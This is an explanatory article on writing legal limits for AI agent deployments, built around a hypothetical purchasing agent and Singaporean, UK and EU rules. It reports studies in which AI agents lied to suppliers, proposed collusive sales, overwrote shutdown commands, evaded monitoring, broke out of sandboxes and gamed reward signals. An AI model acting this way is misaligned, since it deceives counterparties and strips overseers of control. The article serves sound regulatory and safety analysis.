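# Writing legally enforceable limits on AI agent deployments

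## What an AI agent deployment is and what a legal limit on one looks like

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps towards a goal someone has set. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, file expense claims and buy supplies. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its goal, tools and permissions. A deployment is one agent or group of agents working on one task under one set of permissions. A legal limit on a deployment is a binding requirement that caps or prohibits something the agent could otherwise do, such as a spending cap or a date on which the agent must stop. A bounded deployment is one whose task, duration, resources, permissions and end are all settled in advance.

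That definition of an agent is serviceable, but the field has no standard one, as Lassiter and Bent point out in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the metrics and benchmarks used to evaluate agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and use of tools. In a law, the choice of definition decides who has to comply. OpenAI's definition arguably covers a program that follows a fixed script and uses a language model only to read each invoice, but Anthropic's excludes it because the model directs nothing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed systems, includes only those that can do the majority of tasks independently, even if they still rely on a person for critical decisions. A statute with that threshold would miss an agent that a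 person steers at every step, even if the agent could move large sums of money.

### How an agent works

An AI agent deployment is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it. On its own, the model can only write. It becomes an agent when other software gives it instructions, lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input.

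Anthropic gives the example of an employee who asks its model, Claude, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim through the employer's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it has no record of the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. With permission, it reads the policy, changes its plan and continues, whereas a fixed script would have stopped at the error.

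The instructions are ordinary prose. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reproduces some of the instructions for an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. In them, Anthropic tells the model that it owns a vending machine, that its task is to "generate profits from it" by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero. The reproduced lines don't specify how much profit would be enough.

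An agent may also have a memory, a store of information from earlier steps or jobs, which helps it keep track of work that lasts for weeks. It has tools, which are functions it can call to search a stock database, send an email or pay an invoice. One agent can serve as a tool for another. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes set-ups in which a supervising agent hands parts of a job to specialised agents.

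Tools matter most to a drafter because the software that carries out an agent's tool calls can also refuse them. To pay a supplier, for example, the model writes a request specifying the supplier and the amount, and conventional software reads the request and makes the payment. A limit enforced in that software, outside the agent, is a hard limit, which holds whatever the agent does. The same limit written into the agent's instructions works only as long as the model follows them. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a research simulation in which AI agents ran the firms in a coffee supply chain, included a hard limit of this kind. Nearly every trading command used up 30 simulated minutes of a ten-hour business day, so no agent could issue more than 20 such commands a day.

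### An invented purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer with 200 employees deploys an agent to buy its packaging. This hypothetical deployment serves as the test case from here on. The company instructs the agent to keep packaging in stock at the lowest cost. The agent may run for 90 days and spend up to $5,000 per order and $40,000 per month.

With no limits, the agent might buy three years' worth of cardboard and rent a warehouse to hold it, to get a bulk discount and avoid running out. It might also commit the company to a single supplier for years, or falsely tell that supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price.

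Models have used tactics like the fake quote before, though so far in simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its report *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, made up competitors' quotes when negotiating. Across six competitive runs, Claude Opus 5 also paid customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid them $655 and still won.

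This may not fully carry over to a real purchasing department, because the simulated firms had no auditors or lawyers, and the agents were told to make money and given few competing goals. Models also behave differently. When Sugiura and colleagues gave two rival coffee roasters the same revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the pair sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could book the revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such proposal, while other models often accepted. A deployer can replace one model with another, so a regulator can't rely on how the current model behaves. Keeping the sums small doesn't prevent misconduct either. The vending agents started with only $500, and a $5,000 cap on orders doesn't stop an agent from lying to a supplier.

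### What the agent can do and how freely it decides

IMDA separates an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to pursue the goal, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how often a person has to step in.

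An agent's autonomy and its action space vary separately. If the purchasing agent can read stock levels and supplier price lists but cannot place orders, it cannot spend anything on packaging, even if it works all night without approval. If it can pay any supplier in the country but a human buyer must approve each order, it has a large action space and little autonomy. IMDA makes the same contrast with a software-engineering agent. In its most confined form, that agent can list the files in a directory but must ask before reading one. In its freest form, it browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys fixes by itself.

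The distinction also appears, under slightly different names, in work on public administration. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action space, and grades it in five levels. The lowest level covers models that only reason over text someone has supplied, and the highest covers agents whose actions are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The paper treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. In purchasing, for example, a manager's approval does not make a paid order easier to cancel.

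Safin and Balta's main argument is that agency and autonomy constrain each other. The more freely an agent acts, the fewer chances people have to catch its errors, so the narrower its range of possible actions should be. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but they sketch it as a curve without assuming a formal relationship, so a drafter can't use it to set a threshold. They consider wide agency with high autonomy the hardest combination to deploy, as when an agent carries out a whole procurement or contract filing while a person only monitors it. The invented purchasing agent comes close to that below its $5,000 cap.

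A drafter therefore needs separate clauses for action space and for autonomy. The action-space clause is harder to write for computer-use agents, which operate a browser by clicking and typing as a person does. As IMDA points out, such an agent can do anything a person could do with that computer and browser. A list of permitted tools that contains only "browser" restricts very little.

### Who answers for the agent, and under what kind of law

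Several parties usually stand behind a deployment:

- The model provider trains the model and offers access to it.
- The agent platform is the service or software on which people build and run agents, and through which the agents' actions pass.
- The deployer, here the manufacturer, puts the agent to work.
- The user gives the agent its day-to-day requests; in the example this is a buyer in the purchasing department.

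One organisation can hold more than one of these roles, and dividing the duties among them is a drafting problem of its own.

For now, the $5,000 cap in the example is the company's own rule, which it can change whenever it likes. A legal limit requires an instrument that binds the company, such as a statute or a regulation. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. In most countries, a regulation is a set of detailed, binding requirements that a ministry or agency issues under powers a statute gives it. In the European Union, a regulation is a law that the EU's legislature adopts and that applies directly in every member state. The EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, are regulations in this sense, and Safin and Balta treat both as setting hard limits on what an agent may reach and decide.

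A technical standard is a specification published by a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization. It is legally binding only when a statute, regulation or contract requires it. Voluntary guidance, such as Singapore's framework, is advice with no penalty for ignoring it. IMDA writes in the framework that organisations "should consider" defining limits on an agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact, but a company that sets no limits faces no fine under it.

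A single limit can combine these instruments. A statute could require every deployer to declare a maximum order value and enforce it. The statute would be unlikely to set one figure for everyone, such as $5,000, because a sensible ceiling for a company buying cardboard would be far too low for an airline buying fuel. A regulation could define what counts as one order. A technical standard could specify how the payment system checks each request and what record it keeps, and guidance could help small firms choose a figure.

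Lawyers also distinguish between precise rules and broad legal standards, which are unrelated to technical standards. "No order may exceed $5,000" is a rule. The drafter sets the limit in advance, and anyone can check compliance, including a payment system. "The agent's purchases must be proportionate to the company's needs" is a legal standard. A regulator or court decides later what it means in a particular case by applying it to what happened.

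Rules can be both too strict and too loose. The $5,000 rule blocks a $5,200 emergency order needed to keep the production line running, but it allows eight $4,900 orders for boxes nobody needs, which together stay under the monthly cap. The proportionality standard prohibits those eight orders, but a payment system cannot compute "proportionate", and the deployer may not learn where the boundary lay until after the agent has crossed it. Hard limits therefore mostly have to be rules, backed by a legal standard for harmful conduct the rules don't cover.

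Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. The company that wrote "$40,000 per month" probably never considered whether it meant each calendar month or any 30-day period. Ninety days starting in mid-January fall in four calendar months, so the first reading permits $160,000 of spending over that time, while the second permits $120,000.

### The kinds of limit

A rule for bounded deployments can draw on six kinds of limit, and the purchasing agent raises a question under each.

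| Kind of limit | What it fixes | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The task scope: a written statement of what the agent may do, for whom, with what and for what purpose | Does "packaging" include a machine that makes boxes? |
| Autonomy | The autonomy level: a grade for how much the agent decides and does without human approval | Which orders must a buyer approve first? |
| Time and computing | Budgets, meaning fixed maximums, for running time, computing and tool calls | 90 days, but how many supplier searches a day? |
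| Spending | Budgets for money, per transaction and per period | $5,000 per order and $40,000 per month |
| Stopping | Stopping conditions: events after which the agent must cease acting, whether or not it has succeeded | What ends the work before day 90? |
| Acquisitions and effects | What the agent may gain control of, and what it may change in the world outside its task | May it open supplier accounts, rent storage or sign long contracts? |

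The manufacturer's three figures cover only the spending question and part of the one about time. They still allow the agent to sign a five-year supply contract, as long as each order under it stays below $5,000 and each month's total stays below $40,000.

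## Deciding what the rule should restrain: ambition and its measurable proxies

The manufacturer's spending caps don't address an agent that already has enough boxes and keeps going. Ambition is the extent to which an agent keeps seeking more results, resources or influence after its task could count as done. Nobody can measure that directly, so a drafter has to limit a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with ambition, such as spending or running time. Judging whether a proxy is good requires a testable definition of ambition.

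### A testable definition

A test of ambition must define when the agent's task is complete. Suppose the company decides that 60 days' supply of every box size is enough, and the agent reaches that level on day 20. A tester leaves it running, with its money and permissions intact, and records everything it acquires from then on, apart from replacements for the boxes the factory uses. Another year's cardboard would count, as would a warehouse lease, access to the sales forecasts or a bigger budget. The more the agent acquires, the more ambitious it is on this measure.

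Whether an acquisition counts as power-seeking depends on what the agent needed at the time. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, makes a similar distinction. It treats an attack on another agent as self-preservation if the attacker is trying to get the minimum it needs to survive, and as power-seeking if the attacker already has secure resources. In purchasing, opening an account with a second supplier is unremarkable when the first has run out of boxes, but harder to explain when the stockroom is full.

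As a clause, this might read:

> Once the agent has met its completion criterion, it must not acquire goods, money, access or contractual rights beyond what it needs to keep meeting that criterion.

The clause would prohibit buying three years' worth of cardboard, even in orders of $4,900. But the word "needs" makes the clause a legal standard, so it can't serve as a hard limit. It also relies on a criterion the company never wrote, since the instruction to keep packaging in stock at the lowest cost has no endpoint.

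### Maximising and satisficing

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a more formal way to separate an agent that stops at "enough" from one that doesn't. Let *A* be the set of plans open to the agent and *U* a score for how well a plan turns out. The expected score, E[*U*], is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A maximiser picks the plan with the highest expected score:

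$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold *t*:

$$\text{any } a \in A \text{ such that } \mathbb{E}[U(a)] \ge t$$

The blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that scores one point per paperclip and has a target of nine. It can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9.

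Writing the second formula into law would not rule out extreme plans. Suppose *U* is the number of days, out of 90, on which the factory has the boxes it needs, and *t* is 85. Ordering monthly gives an expected score of 87. Buying three years' worth of cardboard and renting a warehouse gives 89.9. Both plans pass, and the formula doesn't determine which one the agent picks. If any plan passes, so does whatever plan a maximiser would choose.

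A related design gives the agent a capped goal, such as "no stock-outs in 90 days", and has it maximise the probability of success. Success is never certain, so there is always room to raise the probability. Suppose ordering stock monthly gives a 99% chance of success and renting a warehouse raises it to 99.9%. If a stock-out would cost the company $1 million, the warehouse is worth renting for up to $9,000. An agent whose goal ignores cost will rent it at any price.

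A capped reward can also fail in the opposite direction, by leading an agent to do too little. In the experiments in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents learned from a reward signal with a provable maximum. In both tasks, they relieved the simulated need that drove the signal and ended the episode without solving the task, although solving it was the better strategy at every setting the researchers checked. When resetting the signal carried a modest penalty, the agents solved the tasks again. A purchasing agent would fail in the same way if it edited the stock count and ordered nothing.

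A drafter also cannot rely on the word "satisficing". *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses it for a method that optimises a primary objective while keeping secondary criteria above a threshold. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an agent as satisficing even if it buys as much cardboard as it can, provided it meets a minimum standard of politeness to suppliers.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

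A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those a human buyer might write. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the top slice. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the warehouse plan scores highest. A maximiser picks it every time, while a random draw from all 1,000 picks it 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% draws from 100 plans, so it picks the warehouse 1% of the time. In general, a quantilizer that uses the top fraction *q* makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was originally, which is ten times in this example.

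That puts a bound on risk, which satisficing doesn't do, but the bound weakens with repetition. If the agent draws a new plan every day for 90 days, the chance that it picks the warehouse at least once is about 60%. The bound also depends on how safe the ordinary plans are, and quantilizers are still theoretical, so the manufacturer can't buy one.

The agents it can buy don't reliably follow any of these formulas. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors in training prevent a model from perfectly satisfying its training objective, which is only a proxy for what the developer intended. A court therefore couldn't conclude that an agent is a maximiser just because its developer trained it to maximise something. The test with the full stockroom avoids this difficulty because it records only what the agent acquires.

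### Why most goals favour gaining resources

A bigger budget would let the purchasing agent buy in bulk. Access to the production schedule would improve its forecasts, and it can prevent a stock-out on day 91 only if it is still running then. Money, access and continued operation would be just as useful to an agent that sells shoes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this point in 2012 as instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate aims make a wide range of final goals easier to achieve, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

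Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline to pursue one at the expense of the rest.

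Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis mathematically in 2021. In a much simplified version of their argument, an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or carry on, which lets it choose between two others. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, and in four of them the agent gets the highest reward by carrying on. They prove a general version, in which options that keep more futures open are optimal for most ways of assigning the rewards.

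Thorstad replies that a real agent has one set of goals, and its behaviour doesn't depend on what a shuffled version of them would look like. The result also depends on how the modeller lays out the possible states. If the modeller replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorem favours going there.

I think a drafter can leave much of this unresolved.

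Thorstad argues against the claim that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. A purchasing rule depends only on the weaker claim that agents sometimes acquire more than their task requires, which his argument does not refute.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the convergence thesis but doubts that it predicts much, except for agents with a good shot at near-absolute power. One reason is that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. A five-year contract, for example, guarantees supply but gives up the freedom to switch suppliers. Whether that makes the agent more powerful depends on what it is trying to do. A clause against "increasing its power" would therefore be very hard to apply, unlike one against contracts longer than six months.

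### What current agents do

In tests, unprompted power-seeking is uncommon. *SysAdmin* (2026) measured a rate of 1.82% across the models and conditions it covered, which included Gemini 2.5 and Grok-4 Fast, both now well behind the frontier. An AI judge did the scoring, and human checkers disagreed with 11 of the 51 positive verdicts they reviewed, so the true rate may be lower. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was instructed to acquire extra privileges and expand beyond its assigned tasks.

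Training can also raise or lower how often a model expresses power-seeking reasoning. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The share of answers with power-seeking or similar reasoning was 25% before the later stages of training, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. However, two AI judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. The benchmark also scores only what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do with access to a company's bank account.

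*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a report in which models sometimes overwrote a shutdown command while solving maths problems, even when explicitly told not to. *CheatBench* (2026) cites recent incidents and tests in which agents trained by reinforcement learning accessed unauthorised information, tried to evade monitoring and broke out of a sandbox to attack outside systems.

This evidence suggests that the deployer's instructions make a large difference, but it doesn't support a legal presumption that every agent seeks resources without limit. The vending agents that lied to suppliers had been told to make as much money as possible. A court can read written instructions like these, unlike a model's inner workings.

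### The long-term planning agent proposal

The main attempt at a legal definition comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024), a short article in *Science*. It defines long-term planning agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

In their article, Michael Cohen and colleagues worry mainly about an agent that aims to maximise its reward while people have the power to withhold it. Such an agent has an incentive to take that power away from them. Testing may not reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test has reason to behave well until it has passed, as Cohen explained in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. He and his colleagues would therefore prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning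 agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

"Sufficiently capable" also needs a proxy. Under the article's proposal, a system would count as dangerously capable if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. Osogami (2025) says in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* that the only specific criterion the article offers is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Cohen called that measure crude in the interview and wasn't sure whether the safe level was ten to the power of twenty-something or thirty-something operations. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, and he accepted that the ban would catch some harmless agents.

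One critic replied in the blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) that the article misdescribes reinforcement learning. A reward in training can make a response more likely next time without the system valuing or seeking rewards. If that is right, the incentive to seize control of the reward doesn't follow from the training method alone. The objection is weaker against the definition, which also covers planners that pursue goals other than reward.

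Osogami objects to training compute as a proxy because much of an agent's reasoning ability now comes from computing it does while running, which a threshold on training compute doesn't count. He would instead cap the number of consecutive actions an agent may take without a person's involvement. Regulators would permit sequences of length *T* only once they had good evidence that sequences of length *T* − 1 were very low-risk. Developers or deployers would submit a list of permitted actions, the proposed cap and the safety evidence. He leaves open which actions should count, and has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

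*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to score how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. Regulators could then set legal ceilings on the scores. Nobody has yet validated the method for this purpose. Persistence also isn't the same as ambition. An agent that tries six suppliers to find one missing box size, then stops, is persistent but unambitious.

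A more basic problem with applying the *Science* proposal to deployments is that it regulates developers, and the manufacturer doesn't train models. A model's training compute is the same whether the company uses it to draft one email or to buy packaging indefinitely. The definition also leaves "long" unspecified, so it is unclear whether a 90-day purchasing job would qualify.

### Three questions for every limit

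These difficulties suggest three questions to ask of any proposed limit:

1. Could an open-ended agent comply and remain open-ended?
2. Can the deployer substitute an unlimited resource for the limited one?
3. Can a court establish the measured fact?

| Proxy | Open-ended agent could comply? | Substitute available? | Provable in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, a small model can have an endless goal | Yes, computing while the agent runs | Yes, from training records |
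| Consecutive actions without approval | Yes, if a person keeps approving the next batch | Yes, larger actions or more agents | Yes, if the rule defines an action and someone logs each one |
| Agency score inside the model | Unknown, as the scores may not track ambition | Possibly, several low-scoring models working together | Not yet |
| Monthly spending | Yes, by buying up to the cap every month | Yes, credit or long contracts | Yes, from payment records |

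None of the four passes all three tests. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* warns that company lawyers will identify the grey areas around a blunt proxy such as a compute cap and advise on how to get around it.

Still, a proxy can be worth having if it reduces harm. The same post points out that nuclear agreements use measurable quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, rather than trying to define weapons that might end humanity. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes a similar case for training compute, which a regulator can estimate before training and verify afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that regulators should update such thresholds and combine them with other metrics.

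The manufacturer's monthly cap fails the first two questions, but it limits the agent's payments over 90 days to $160,000, even on the looser reading of "month". That is a good reason to keep it. But the rule should state that the cap exists to limit losses, so that a deployer can't cite compliance with it as evidence that the agent stops when it should.

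## What current guidance and law ask of deployers

The manufacturer set its own $40,000 monthly cap. Official guidance encourages such limits, but most of it is voluntary and leaves the figures to the deployer. Some binding law also applies, since a company is generally responsible for what its software does. But that law mostly concerns consumers and personal data, and it wouldn't stop the agent from buying a three-year supply of cardboard.

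### Singapore's three limits

IMDA published the current version of Singapore's voluntary framework, 1.5, on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The framework describes each of its three limits, on tools, autonomy and area of impact, in some detail.

IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web. The purchasing agent needs stock levels, price lists and a way to place orders, but not payroll data.

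It is harder to say whether the agent needs the sales forecasts. They would help it keep packaging in stock at the lowest cost, but so would an account with a warehouse company. Least privilege is only as strict as the description of the task, so an open-ended task can justify giving the agent almost any tool.

To limit autonomy, IMDA suggests making agents follow standard operating procedures for routine work. The manufacturer could require its agent to check the stock, compare quotes from approved suppliers and then order enough for 60 days. OCBC, a Singaporean banking group that contributed a case study, goes further and lets its agents start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them. The agents draft memos on how private-banking clients acquired their wealth, and people make the final decisions.

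The same restriction would suit a purchasing agent. If the agent could run only when the stock of a certain box fell below a reorder point, it couldn't keep buying when the stockroom was full. That comes closer to limiting ambition than a spending cap does. The agent could still order too much each time it ran, and the company would have to make sure the agent couldn't change the reorder point.

Limits on the area of impact include closed environments with little network or data access and ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. These work well for an agent that tests code. But a purchasing agent has most of its impact outside the computer, and switching it off doesn't cancel contracts it has already signed.

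### Permissions that expire

IMDA also recommends limiting an agent's permissions to a set time or a single session, and preventing the agent from passing them on. If the purchasing agent's permission to place orders expires after day 90, the agent can't buy anything on day 91, even if someone forgets to switch it off. If the permission is also non-transferable, the agent can't create ten helpers and give each of them access to the ordering system.

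Permissions can last for different periods. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, a user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a system command can be permanent for a project. IMDA includes CodeBuddy as a case study and sets no maximum duration, so a ten-year permission would count as time-bound, just as a 90-day one does.

Another recommendation is that people shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a buyer at the manufacturer may approve orders of up to $2,000, that buyer couldn't authorise an agent to place $5,000 orders. This rule could be useful in a statute because the legislature could rely on the company's existing limits instead of choosing a figure. It does little when the person who sets up the agent is a finance director with no spending limit.

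These permissions work only if the company knows which agent is acting. IMDA advises giving each agent a unique identity, linking it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keeping all identities in a central system. It acknowledges that many existing identity systems rely on fixed permissions and work poorly when one agent acts for several people or creates other agents.

### A preference for deterministic limits

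IMDA wants limits to be deterministic where possible, meaning that software applies them the same way every time, as with a hard limit. If a limit is less reliable, the deployer should add monitoring or human review.

IMDA accepts that fixed rules don't suit every risk. Harmful content, for example, takes so many forms that a second AI model may be better at detecting it. The purchasing agent needs both kinds of control. A payment system can reject a $5,200 order, but it can't detect an invented quote in an email to a supplier. A model that reads outgoing emails might, although it would make mistakes.

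The framework leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The manufacturer could set a cap of $5 million a month and enforce it perfectly. If a regulator made these recommendations compulsory as they stand, companies would enforce their limits better but wouldn't necessarily set lower ones.

### How Dayos sorted its IT tickets

Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent that handles every internal request. Before the launch, it scored each type of ticket on how much damage a mistake would do, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. According to IMDA's case study, the scores produced three tiers:

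| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

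The tiers are a good model for a rule because they give the agent a different degree of freedom for each kind of action. The percentages describe the mix of tickets Dayos receives and aren't limits. A month with many forgotten passwords would raise the first figure even if nobody changed the agent's permissions.

The boundaries are also ambiguous. A request to open a shared folder looks like an access request, which the agent may handle by itself, but granting it could also count as modifying permissions, which the agent is not allowed to do. The agent classifies the tickets itself, so a mistake could give it more freedom than Dayos intended. To make the third tier a hard limit, Dayos would need to deny the agent the technical ability to change permissions.

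Reversibility is just as hard to judge. An engineer can reset a password again, but that doesn't undo whatever an impostor read in the meantime. Dayos has a reviewer audit a sample of the automated tickets biweekly, which might catch this kind of mistake too late. The case study reports that the switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rate, so it doesn't show whether Dayos set the right limits.

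In a purchasing version, a $400 order for standard boxes would belong in the first tier because it is minor and probably cancellable, but three hundred such orders could fill a warehouse. A scheme that scores each type of action separately won't flag this unless it also adds the actions together.

### Where companies have chosen numbers

Other companies described in the framework have also set numerical limits. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a signed digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may access, which expenses it may accept and how large the final bank transfer may be. That maximum is total base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential does not allow.

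That ceiling is a better proxy than a round number because it is based on the size of the job. The manufacturer could do something similar by capping each month's spending at the cost of the boxes it expects to use, plus 10%. If the factory normally spends $15,000, an agent trying to buy three years' worth of cardboard would reach this cap much sooner than a $40,000 one. Someone other than the agent would have to estimate the expected use.

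Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean compliance company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. Each answer goes through two automated checks, and the agent revises it if it falls short. As a simple stopping condition, the system ends the attempt if the answer still fails after three rounds.

### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the binding rules come mostly from laws that predate current AI agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law, explained how consumer law applies to agents in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026). According to its summary, a business that uses an agent to process refunds or recommend products is responsible if the agent does something illegal. *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a commentary by the law firm RPC, adds that the business is responsible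 for an AI agent in the same way as for a human one.

The guidance isn't binding, but the law behind it is. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a business that breaks consumer protection rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. These powers took effect in April 2025. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the CMA also expects businesses to have people review their agents' performance regularly and to correct an agent's workflow promptly when it produces unlawful results.

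If the manufacturer also sold storage boxes to households, and an agent handling complaints wrongly told customers that they had no right to a refund, consumer law would apply. It wouldn't apply to the purchasing agent's invented quote, because the supplier is a business. The supplier would have to rely on more general law, such as the law of misrepresentation. In both cases, the law penalises the result but doesn't require the manufacturer to limit the agent in advance, so the company can decide how to prevent it.

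The CMA also works on agents with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's foresight paper of 31 March 2026, *The Future of Agentic AI*, is meant to inform debate and imposes no duties.

On 30 October, the four regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) covers the regulators' current work and how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents, but it doesn't create new limits. On 16 November, the DRCF (2026) members sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expect from firms that bring personal agents to market. Both documents focus on personal agents rather than, for example, an agent that buys packaging for a factory.

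The ICO may produce something with more force. On 8 October it opened a six-week call for evidence on agentic AI to help it write guidance and a statutory code. In *AI agents*, a commentary on the announcement, Neely (2026) reports that the ICO had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent agent tests. The ICO was making enquiries and had not found anyone in breach. The code is still only a plan, and as a data-protection code it would probably contain little about limits on how much an agent may buy.

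For financial products, the FCA set out its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). They cover technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. An agent that arranges borrowing, makes payments or takes investment decisions for consumers could bring its developer under financial regulation, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the FCA wants such agents to have clear limits and has described good and poor practice. This matters to a drafter because a financial regulator already supervises many firms that move money, and a payment firm is well placed to enforce a spending cap.

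### The European Union

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used to recruit staff, assess individuals' creditworthiness or decide who gets into a school or university, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Buying cardboard is not on the list, but if the manufacturer used a second agent to screen job applicants, that agent would probably count as high-risk.

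The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and monitor how the system works. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk. The Act requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. This requirement is precise, but it applies to the company's records and doesn't limit what the agent may do.

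The EU AI Act's prohibitions on certain uses of AI have applied since 2 February 2025. The version adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these duties until as late as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A drafter who relies on these duties should take the dates from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

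The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers agents of any risk level that handle personal data. An organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose. The law also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, such as rejecting a job applicant. Spain's data-protection authority has issued advice on the permissions organisations should give to agents. The advice isn't binding, but organisations must still comply with the GDPR duties behind it.

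The GDPR's necessity requirement is the closest these laws come to limiting how far an agent may go in pursuing its task. Once the purchasing agent has 60 days' worth of boxes, collecting more details about the suppliers' sales staff would be hard to justify. Like the draft clause against acquiring more than the task needs, the requirement leaves a court to decide what was necessary. It also covers only personal data, so it wouldn't stop the agent from renting a warehouse if no personal data were involved.

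### The United States

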